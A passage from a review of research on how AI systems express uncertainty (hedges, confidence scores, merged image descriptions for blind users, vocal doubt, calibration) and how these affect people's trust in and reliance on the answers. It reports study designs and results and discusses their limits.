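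People also paid little attention to how confident the captions were. The service gave four captions a confidence of 5–25%, and all four were wrong. It gave four others 94–99%, and two of those were roughly right. The other two were the broccoli caption and "a horse standing on top of a lush green field", which had 98% confidence and described a picture of an alligator on a golf course. In one of the negative conditions, the horse caption opened with "There's no way I'm wrong about this". The scores were overconfident, but a user who rejected the four low-confidence captions would have avoided four errors without losing a correct caption. Average trust was 2.0 for the high-confidence captions and 1.96 for the low-confidence ones.

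MacLeod and colleagues conclude that negative framing also encourages distrust of low-confidence captions. But for those captions, the only significant effect of framing they report is on how detailed the captions seemed.

Every caption in the experiment came with some statement of confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people trust "I think that's a cat" less than "That's a cat", or whether a hedge of any kind is better than none. Participants also didn't have to act on the captions, so the ratings measure trust and perceived helpfulness, not reliance. The result suggests that mentioning error explicitly may make people a little more suspicious of answers that already seem odd.

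### Hedges placed by researchers and by a model

In September 2026, Poelitz and colleagues reported a larger experiment that did include a condition without hedges and also varied which answers were hedged. In the puzzle they used, one player, the Helper, sees a pattern of four pieces and describes them one at a time. The other player, the Worker, has to find each one among 24 similar pieces. If the Helper asks for "the pink piece" and several are pink, the Worker may pick the wrong one without the Helper knowing.

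The researchers showed 210 people recordings of a person playing as the Helper with an AI as the Worker. Participants took the Helper's point of view and rated, for each move, how likely it was from 0 to 100 that the AI had picked the right piece. They also chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or check, or give a more specific instruction. Everyone saw the same moves, and the AI was right on only 36% of them.

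Each participant saw one of five versions:

- **Original:** the AI's own message, which often just repeated the Helper's words.
- **Described:** the original message plus a precise description of the piece the AI had picked.
- **Hedged:** the described message, with an expression of doubt added to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. The researchers placed these hedges using the correct answers.
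- **Self-hedged:** the described message with the same hedges, placed according to the model's own uncertainty.
- **Visible board:** the original message, with a view of the pieces the AI had placed.

| Version | Average rating of being right | Rating gap between right and wrong moves | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.6 | −0.1 | 79% | 78% |
| Described | 67.3 | 16.8 | 79% | 57% |
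| Hedged | 56.1 | 27.7 | 74% | 36% |
| Self-hedged | 61.5 | 8.8 | 60% | 50% |
| Visible board | 53.7 | 26.6 | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the messages included the researchers' hedges and descriptions of what the AI had placed, people did about as well as those who could see the board. Much of that improvement came from the descriptions. If the Helper asks for a pink spiral and the AI reports placing a blue one, the mistake is obvious without a hedge. Descriptions alone raised the gap between ratings of right and wrong moves by about 17 points. Adding hedges raised it by a further 11 points, which was not statistically significant.

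The hedges had a clearer effect on people's choices. For the wrong moves that the researchers had hedged, acceptance fell from 59% with descriptions alone to 34% with hedges. Across all wrong moves, it fell by about 21 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant. Acceptance of right moves fell by 5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Self-hedged version shows what happens without an answer key. To place those hedges, the researchers asked the model, in a separate request, for the probability that each of the 24 pieces was the intended one. They then computed the *entropy* of these probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread:

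H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the probability of piece i, and the sum runs over all the pieces. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all the probability on one piece and about 1.39 when it splits the probability evenly among four. The researchers added a hedge whenever entropy was above 1.34. They chose that threshold so that hedges would be about as common as errors across all the recorded games.

In this experiment, 29 of the 42 moves hedged this way (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all the moves were wrong, hedging at random would have done nearly as well. The AUROC of the model's confidence on these moves was 0.5, the same as guessing.

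People heeded the misplaced hedges, and their acceptance of right moves that carried one fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves with a hedge fell less, from 57% to 41%. Overall, the self-placed hedges reduced acceptance of right moves by about 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7, compared with descriptions alone. With 42 people in each group, these differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the hedges did harm. It does give good evidence that they worked less well than the researchers' identically worded hedges.

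If a good decision means accepting a right move or declining a wrong one, people made good decisions on about 43% of moves with the original messages, 56% with descriptions, 67% with the researchers' hedges and 54% with the model's. These figures depend on how often the AI was wrong. If it had been right 90% of the time and acceptance rates had stayed the same, they would be about 73%, 75%, 73% and 59%, respectively. People would probably accept more moves from a better AI, but the calculation shows that caution looks better when the AI is very poor.

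Hedged messages also made the AI less pleasant to work with. People rated the smoothness of the interaction at 4.1 out of 5 with the original messages, 3.3 with the researchers' hedges and 3.0 with a visible board. A company that chose its wording from satisfaction ratings would pick the original messages, even though people were worst at spotting mistakes with them.

Researchers can also assign hedges at random. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) did this with AI explanations, which had a hedged, neutral or confident tone regardless of whether they contained errors. Random placement is a good way to isolate the effect of the wording, but it can't show whether hedges help people find errors, because the placement is unrelated to the errors. If researchers use the correct answers to decide where to hedge, they can measure roughly the most that people could gain from good placement. Only hedges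 based on the model's own uncertainty show what users could gain today, and that gain depends on how accurate the model's uncertainty estimates are.

A further test suggests why the model's uncertainty was a poor guide. Poelitz and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 increasingly vague instructions, and the models' uncertainty rose along with their errors. But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while uncertainty barely changed. The models often switched from the right piece to a single look-alike and were almost as confident in it. Similarly, a model shown a mink that resembles an otter may give the wrong label without hedging.

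On their own, the models expressed vague doubt on less than 1% of turns. GPT-4.1 asked the Helper to clarify on 3.5% of turns with images, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often on turns where the AI in the recorded games had picked the wrong piece. Asking has an advantage over hedging because the answer may prevent the mistake.

In the puzzle, the Helper knows which piece is right and only has to find out which one the AI picked. But a person who asks what animal is in a photo doesn't know the answer, so they are much less able to check a precise label such as "a Eurasian otter".

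### Showing where descriptions disagree

Current assistants often describe a picture in a paragraph or more, and one hedge at the start doesn't tell the user which details are doubtful. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tried to solve this for blind users by comparing several descriptions of the same picture. (An MLLM is a multimodal large language model, which here means the same as a vision-language model.) Their system works in four steps:

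1. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe the picture three times.
2. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the nine descriptions into single facts and groups those about the same thing.
3. It merges them into one description. Where the facts conflict, it joins the alternatives with "or" and can add how many descriptions support each, as in "a small side table (56%) or a nightstand (11%)".
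4. It writes a short summary of what the models agreed on, what they disagreed on and what only one of them mentioned.

The method needs no access to a model's internal probabilities. It uses disagreement as the sign of doubt, much as one would when asking a single model the same question many times. It also gives the user the alternatives. For example, "an otter or a mink" is more helpful than "I think it's an otter" to someone who knows that minks live nearby.

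Fifteen blind or low-vision people tested it on nine difficult pictures, including a map, a medicine bottle and a blurry photo of a trading card. They got a single description for three of the pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description with its summary for the remaining three. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable.

| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
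|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable claims reported per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong claims correctly reported (total) | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Unverifiable claims correctly reported (total) | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms (total) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1–7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People reported nearly five times as many claims with the merged description as with a single one. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 88% of their reports were correct with the merged description, compared with 78% with a single one, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything.

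The fivefold increase exaggerates the benefit because nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one. Someone who saw only one description would never have encountered some of the errors that people caught. Chen and colleagues did not measure the share of errors that people noticed, or whether they understood the picture correctly, either of which would be a fairer test. They also chose pictures that were likely to produce disagreement, so the fall in perceived reliability was probably justified here, but it might not be for clear photos.

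In their comments on the single descriptions, participants reported 24 claims, of which 13 seemed unreliable because they lacked detail and 5 because of wording such as "appears to be". One woman asked herself "is this reliable?" when she heard such wording. She judged a description of a bar chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be" and "sounded more factual", but the chart was one of the pictures whose descriptions had the most factual errors. Trusting a description because it had no hedges would be sensible if the model hedged where it was likely to be wrong.

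Once people could compare descriptions, they largely stopped relying on such clues. Inconsistency prompted 97 of the 101 reports with the list and 112 of the 118 with the merged version. But inconsistency can also mislead. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. Errors that the models share are more dangerous. If all three models call a mink an otter, the summary will list the otter under agreements, and the user will have more reason to believe it.

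Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred the variations to a single description, and 11 liked the summary best. They disagreed about how to show the level of support. Five preferred to hear which models supported each version, four preferred percentages and four wanted no indication at all. Only two chose phrases such as "moderately supported", which several others found ambiguous or confusing. MacLeod and colleagues found no difference between the effects of words and numbers on trust, but people may still strongly prefer one to the other.

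### Doubt in the voice

People who hear an answer can also pick up doubt from the speaker's tone and hesitations. Voice assistants have traditionally left these cues out. *Look at Me When I Talk to You* (2021) reports that Amazon's Alexa sounded sure of its answers, and that people took longer to notice when it was mistaken. The researchers based this on their impressions of recorded conversations and did not compare Alexa with a more hesitant assistant.

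Expressing doubt through tone of voice could suit blind users well because it adds no words to an answer. But many of them speed up speech, which might hide the tone. *Toward Effective Communication of AI-Based Decisions in Assistive Tools* (Akter, Swaminathan and Kapadia, 2024) tested this with 151 visually impaired and 170 sighted people. Six actors recorded three short sentences, such as "He is on a new medication", with no hedging words, once in a confident tone and once in a doubtful one. Each participant heard all 36 recordings at one speed and rated how confident the speaker sounded, from 1 to 5.

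| Playback speed | Visually impaired, confident tone | Visually impaired, doubtful tone | Sighted, confident tone | Sighted, doubtful tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.46 | 1.97 | 3.70 | 1.98 |
| 1.5 times | 3.68 | 1.97 | 3.61 | 1.94 |
| 2 times | 3.47 | 2.29 | 3.62 | 2.02 |
| 2.5 times | 3.38 | 2.23 | 3.39 | 2.25 |

Visually impaired listeners heard the difference best at 1.5 times normal speed. At double speed, doubtful recordings sounded noticeably less doubtful to them. Sighted listeners did well up to double speed but worse above it. Akter and colleagues therefore suggest that assistive tools play such messages at 1.5 to 2 times normal speed, even for people who usually set their screen readers faster.

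Visually impaired listeners could still hear the difference in tone at 2.5 times normal speed. Only 17% of them could write down a test sentence correctly at that speed, yet their ratings of confident and doubtful recordings differed by more than a point. Those who normally sped up audio and video were better at hearing doubt than those who didn't.

The study used human actors trying to sound sure or unsure, while most screen readers use synthetic voices. Nobody heard a label for a picture or had to decide whether to believe one. The results show that listeners can recognise a doubtful tone, but they may not use it when deciding what to believe. Participants in the sessions with Twitter users understood the written hedges perfectly well and still believed the captions.

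Hesitation is another spoken sign of doubt. People often say "uh" or "um" before something hard to name, so an assistant could do the same before a label it is unsure of. Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, had people in Ireland play an online game with a synthetic voice. Participants alternated between naming pictures of everyday objects and picking out the ones the voice named. For some participants the voice spoke fluently, and for others it began with "uh, um". The researchers analysed 56 people's ratings of the voice's competence and dependability from before and after the game.

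The fluent voice's competence ratings fell significantly over the game, while the hesitant voice's hardly changed. Jacka and colleagues had expected the hesitant voice to seem less competent. Ratings of how human or flexible the voices seemed did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that hesitation may have made the voice seem more authentic because it suited a game in which each player could see things the other couldn't.

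The game was short, the voice was prerecorded, and participants never learned whether they had picked the right picture. They had little evidence of how competent the voice was, so the ratings mostly reflect how it came across. The hesitations were built into one version of the voice and did not indicate which names were likely to be wrong. Jacka and colleagues raise the ethical concern that hesitations could make an assistant in healthcare, education or finance seem more credible than it is.

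## Experiments on hedged answers to text questions

The most direct test of the phrase "I'm not sure, but" used medical questions instead of pictures. It had more participants than the image experiments that expressed doubt in words, and one group saw the same answers without hedges. Its results are relevant to image labelling, but a sighted person can look at a photo and judge whether "otter" is plausible, while few readers can tell whether an answer about a rare disease is right.

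### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. They chose questions that most people couldn't answer from memory or with one quick search. Participants could use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links, from a fictional search assistant. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

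One group saw the answers without hedges. In a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
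|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in it and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. All three differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could be due to chance.

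The changes in agreement and accuracy imply that people who saw first-person hedges accepted the AI's wrong answers roughly 15 percentage points less often and its right answers about as often. General suspicion alone can't explain the gain in accuracy. The AI was right exactly half the time, so people who rejected more of its answers at random would have lost as many right answers as they gained.

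Kim and colleagues also split the results by whether the AI's answer was right and whether it was hedged. The questions were yes-or-no, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer got the question right. The last column below therefore also shows the share of wrong answers that people rejected.

| Answers people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
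| AI, no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the assistant in general. People who saw them rejected 44% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33% in the group that saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges treated unhedged answers much as the no-hedge group did, but rejected more of the hedged answers, including more of the correct ones.

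If that pattern is real, the impersonal wording may suit an assistant that mostly hedges wrong answers, because its users should doubt the hedged answers and keep accepting the others. But the pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, with only about 180 answers in each hedged or unhedged cell.

The evidence that first-person hedges work better is also weaker than it looks. They had a significant effect and the other wording didn't, but that doesn't show that the two differ. When Kim and colleagues compared them directly, only willingness to use the AI differed significantly. Some of the first-person hedges also included "I would guess", which may sound less sure than "it seems like".

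When the researchers asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's own limits, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question. This fits the idea that "I'm not sure" attributes the uncertainty to the speaker and "It's not clear" to the evidence. A few people in both groups were more cynical, and one thought the AI hedged "to absolve it of responsibility".

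Random hedges would help less if the AI were more accurate. A first-person hedge on a particular answer lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8 when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, random first-person hedges would lower their accuracy overall once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 57%. Image assistants should exceed both figures on clear photos of common things, so their hedges would be useful only if they fell on wrong answers more often than random hedges would.

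People without AI were the most accurate, at 74%. They used their own internet searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% among people who saw unhedged AI answers. With first-person hedges, people therefore regained most, but not all, of the accuracy they lost by having an unreliable assistant.

### What models know and what readers think they know

To hedge in the right places, an AI assistant needs a signal of which answers are doubtful. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's internal confidence its answers convey to readers. Across two experiments, 301 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's internal confidence from its token probabilities, which readers didn't see.

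In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style.

| Model | Questions | AUROC, model's internal confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers were right, while readers could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than by guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the *discrimination gap*. There was also a *calibration gap*, meaning that readers' confidence was further from the models' accuracy than the models' own confidence was. On multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers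 than other readers.

The researchers chose questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high. In ordinary use, a model may be highly confident about most of its answers, so there would be less difference in confidence for any wording to convey.

The second experiment varied the wording and length of the answers. The researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Some responses gave only the statement of confidence and the answer, in about 9 words.

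Readers' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", for all three models. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading superficially and using length as a sign of accuracy.

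The prompts changed more than how certain the answers sounded. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure of a correct physics answer, it also argued against the answer, wrongly claiming that two carts stuck together might be moving in different directions. Some of the readers' doubt may therefore have come from such arguments rather than from the phrase "I am not sure". A designer who asks a model to sound less certain about an image could likewise get spurious reasons to doubt a correct label, such as "otter".

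The researchers used their existing ratings to simulate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Different people had seen the same question with differently worded answers. The researchers kept only the ratings where the wording fit, such as "not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed, although readers generally remained less well calibrated than the models.

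Participants in the experiment saw "I am sure" on doubtful answers as often as on good ones, and received no feedback that would have revealed this. People who spent weeks using an assistant whose wording matched the reliability of its answers might learn to rely on its hedges more than these participants did.

Matched wording did not improve people's own answers. It gave them a better idea of which of the model's answers were wrong, but they didn't know the right ones. Participants answered the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Overall, people scored 51% with GPT-3.5's help and 45% with PaLM 2's, slightly below the models' own 52% and 47%.

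The accept-or-check rule predicts this for people who can't check. Kim and colleagues' participants became more accurate with randomly placed hedges, probably because they could look things up. Participants in the simulation had hedges that matched the model's confidence, but they could rely only on their own knowledge.

### How much doubt to express

In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a game in which players use clues to find the right words on a board, with help from a simulated AI. The AI's advice expressed low, medium or high uncertainty, depending on the group. Trust, satisfaction and performance in the game were all highest with medium uncertainty, whether or not the advice was accurate.

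One possible explanation is that people dismiss very doubtful advice and follow very confident advice too readily, but consider advice that is moderately hedged. Codenames players can see the board and judge whether a suggested word fits the clue, so in that respect they are more like a person looking at a photo than a reader of medical answers.

The results don't justify hedging every answer moderately, because users would have no way to tell which ones to check, as with Model C. The experiment tested fixed levels of doubt, so it doesn't show how any of them would compare with hedges that vary with the risk of error. Xu and colleagues recommend putting accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

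The effect of a phrase also depends on what else the assistant says. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look the question up later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and got none for choosing to look it up.

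Fifty people played with two AIs on the same 30 questions. One AI used certain phrases and moderate ones such as "I'm pretty sure it's". The other used the same moderate phrases and doubtful ones such as "It could be". People relied on 95% of the certain replies and 10% of the doubtful ones. They relied on moderate replies about half the time, but about 5 points more often when the replies came from the AI that also used doubtful phrases. The difference was largest for phrases such as "I'm pretty sure" and "I think", at nearly 20%.

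So "I think it's an otter" should sound more doubtful from an assistant that usually states its labels flatly than from one that constantly hedges. This somewhat helps current assistants, which rarely hedge. But an assistant that often expresses doubt may lose users. In the experiment, 40% of participants wanted to play another round with the doubtful AI, compared with 74% for the confident one.

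In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on doubtful replies to about 15% of maths questions but only 7% of law questions, perhaps because they expect computers to be good at calculation. Opening a reply with "I'm happy to help!" also raised reliance by about 3%, although the phrase has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

These experiments exaggerate how much wording matters in ordinary use, because participants had almost nothing else to judge the answers by. Kim and colleagues' participants could read the whole answer, and a hedge lowered their agreement with it by only 6 to 14 points. People who can see the label and the photo will probably give the hedge even less weight when the label looks right to them.

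### Whether people check more

Users can lose confidence in an answer and still accept it. Kim and colleagues therefore asked participants what they had based each of their own answers on, and recorded clicks on the AI's links. They found no significant differences in the use of sources between the groups that saw AI answers. But within the group that saw first-person hedges, participants reported searching the internet 34% of the time when the AI's answer was hedged and 23% of the time when it was not. They also reported using hedged answers less often.

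The clicks don't show the same increase. In that group, people clicked on links slightly less often for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, though the difference could easily be chance. Participants also seem to have overstated how much they read, since they said they relied on the linked sources for 64–72% of answers but opened a link for only 31–35%. Some had read only the titles of the links and taken those as confirmation. The reported increase in internet searching may also be too high, since the researchers didn't log searches.

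Villavicencio and colleagues recorded both clicks and searches in their 2026 experiment, in which people answered similar medical questions with GPT-4o mini's help. Participants had links and a Google search panel on the same page, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. There were 48 people in each of four groups:

- **No uncertainty:** the answer alone.
- **Whole answer:** a bar with one uncertainty score.
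- **Words:** red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.
- **Relations between claims:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score.

| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Words | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said they used the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 63.5% | 74.3% |
| Confidence in their own answers (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 4.16 | 3.96 |
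| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy or made people check significantly more. The diagram made people check less. Those who saw it opened fewer links and searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. They also became less confident in their own answers, so greater confidence doesn't explain why they checked less.

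Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people examined the diagram instead of outside sources. The diagram let them weigh the arguments and see where the model was unsure, which may have felt like checking the answer. But a model's scores for its own arguments can't reveal a mistake the model hasn't detected. The layout may have mattered as much as the scores, because only this group saw the answer arranged as an argument. Adding a group that saw the diagram without scores would have separated the two effects.

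The participants who saw some form of uncertainty but didn't verify the answers gave two main reasons. Some trusted the AI. Others were satisfied with its answers because the information seemed reliable or the AI had "summarized all key information". Twelve of these 21 people had seen the diagram, five the single score and four the shaded words.

Other participants did take uncertainty as a reason to check. One said that a score of around 50% meant they "had to really dig". But some complained that they didn't know where the scores came from, or noticed that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers. These complaints were reasonable, because the researchers deliberately used the models' scores without testing whether they were calibrated. Some people found the shaded words a useful guide to what needed checking, while others found them distracting.

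Many people in the group shown no uncertainty still checked the answers, because they knew from experience that AI makes mistakes. The group opened links on 56% of questions, well above the rate in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The participants were mostly graduates, and the search tools were prominent on the page. Making answers easy to check may therefore do more than adding a warning, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

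Checking also didn't guarantee a right answer. One participant described verifying everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the questions wrong.

The displays in this experiment used scores, colours and a diagram, so a hedged sentence might have had a different effect. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares percentages, category labels and sentences directly.

### The same doubt in different languages

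Most of these experiments tested English speakers in the United States. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether people respond to hedges the same way in other languages. They recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person saw hard geography questions, such as one about the capital of Kiribati, with 30 in English and 30 in the other language. As in the earlier trivia game, participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer.

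People relied on replies in Japanese more than on replies of similar strength in English, whether the wording was doubtful, moderate or certain. The same people answered in both languages, so differences in how trusting they were couldn't explain the results. When replies expressed certainty, people relied on them 79% of the time in Japanese, compared with 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones.

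Rathi and colleagues' explanation is that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them as signs of doubt. Models also hedge more often in Japanese than in English. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to include an expression of confidence with each answer, 59% of the expressions it used in Japanese were doubtful, while in English nearly all were moderate or certain. An assistant could therefore hedge more often in Japanese without making its users any more careful.

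The researchers combined the two sides of the problem in one figure. They multiplied the share of confident replies that were wrong by the share of confident replies that people relied on:

risk of overreliance = P(wrong | confident wording) × P(user relies | confident wording)

For GPT-4o, this is 0.113 × 0.663, or about 7.5%, in English and 0.149 × 0.789, or about 11.7%, in Japanese. The formula assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong reply as on a right one. That is reasonable when they can't see the answer, but it would overstate the risk for people who can spot some errors in a photo's label. The formula also combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography questions.

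The phrases were not exact translations across languages. The researchers took common phrases from the models' output and had speakers of each language sort them into weak, moderate and strong. If the Japanese raters had a different idea of "weak", the Japanese phrases in that group may have expressed less doubt than the English ones. Even so, a developer can't assume that a translation of "I'm not sure, but I think" will affect users the same way as the original.

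Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on flat statements even more than on expressions of certainty. However, when Tao and colleagues asked people to rate how confident sentences sounded, "I'm positive" scored higher than a flat statement. A flat statement may not sound especially confident, but it gives people no reason to consider whether it could be wrong. "This is an otter" may therefore discourage checking more than "I'm certain this is an otter".

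### Looking at the picture

Sighted users can check an image label by looking at the photo again, while readers of medical answers have no check that quick. If the assistant writes "I'm not sure, but I think it's an otter" and the animal is clearly a dog, a second look will catch the mistake. A hedge could have a larger effect in such cases than it did on medical answers, because acting on it takes a second instead of a web search, although users would probably notice such a clear mistake without a hedge. The remaining errors look right to the user, such as a mink labeled "otter". For these errors, sighted users are in much the same position as readers of medical answers, and blind users are in that position with every photo.

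Explanations may also work differently with images. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study couldn't use a long explanation to judge an answer on a subject they didn't know. But if an assistant says that the animal in a photo is an otter because of its thick, tapering tail, the user can look for the tail. A longer answer could therefore help people find errors in image labels, provided the features it mentions are visible and distinguish the animals. If the photo shows only a wet head, the extra detail may make the label more convincing without helping the user check it.

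An AI's answer is probably harder to check independently when the question is about a photo. Kim and colleagues' participants could type a medical question into a search engine, and the AI's answers came with links. A user who doesn't recognise an animal in a photo can look up the assistant's label and compare pictures, but this tends to favour the assistant's answer. Someone who searches for "otter" will find many wet brown animals like the one in the photo, and may never see a picture of a mink.

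Rejecting a wrong label also helps the user less than rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer. Kim and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, so everyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had four options, and only a third of the answers they chose in place of the model's were right. Someone who rejects the label "otter" has to choose from every other animal the image could show. Hedges therefore probably improve accuracy less for image labels than for yes-or-no questions, unless the assistant also names the alternatives.

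## Experiments that vary whether stated confidence is deserved

A hedge or a confidence score can help only if it is deserved. The image experiment with three classifiers couldn't separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy, because its least accurate classifier was also its worst calibrated. Other researchers have deliberately made an AI's confidence right or wrong, or have told people afterwards whether the AI was correct.

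### Three AIs with the same accuracy

In the first experiment of *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified photos as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each photo, they chose a city, saw a simulated AI's choice and its confidence as a percentage, and chose again. The AI was right on 70% of the photos in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People practised on 10 photos and then labelled 30, and nobody told them which answers were right.

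In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people during practice whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also marked each answer and reported the AI's accuracy at the end of practice. As before, participants got no feedback on the 30 photos that followed.

| | AI's average confidence 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice adopted, no help | 40% | 57% | 70% |
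| Gain in accuracy, no help | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Advice adopted, with help | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy, with help | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, miscalibration in either direction lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points. They followed more wrong advice when the AI overstated its confidence and rejected more correct advice when it understated it. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and only 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, although adoption of the AI's advice ranged from 40% to 70%.

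The 10-point shifts probably mattered because unaided people were right on 65% of these photos, so they should have followed the AI only when it was more likely than that to be right. Each score was within 15 points of the AI's average. The well-calibrated AI's scores fell on both sides of 65%, so people could take its advice on some photos and keep their own answer on others. The overconfident AI's scores ran from about 65% to 95%, so it nearly always looked more accurate than they were. Someone who always followed it would have scored 70%. If people started at the usual 65%, those with the overconfident AI reached about 72% and those with the well-calibrated one reached about 77%, better than people or the AI alone.

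With help, about three quarters of people recognised the miscalibration, but their accuracy hardly improved. They could have subtracted 10 points from the overconfident AI's scores and then used them as well as anyone. Instead, they trusted its predictions less, and adoption fell from 70% to 46%, well below the 59% for the well-calibrated AI. The warning may have caused some of this drop, because its example was an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the real one.

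"Well calibrated" here means only that the average confidence matched the accuracy, which is a weak standard. Still, Li and colleagues showed, as the three-classifier experiment could not, that misstated confidence can make people worse at labelling images even when the AI's labels are just as accurate.

### Calibrating a forecast

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, corrected models that were already miscalibrated. They trained one neural network to predict rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay a loan. They then used *isotonic regression*, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often the event happened in past cases, without changing their order. The calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, while accuracy stayed within half a point.

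In the rain experiment, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity. For each of 20 days, they saw a model's predicted chance of rain, rated how likely they were to cancel, learned whether it had rained, and rated their trust in the model. In the other experiment, 175 people acted as loan officers. Calibration alone did not significantly change people's trust or how closely their decisions followed the model's predictions.

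The researchers also tried a correction from *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller:

perceived probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

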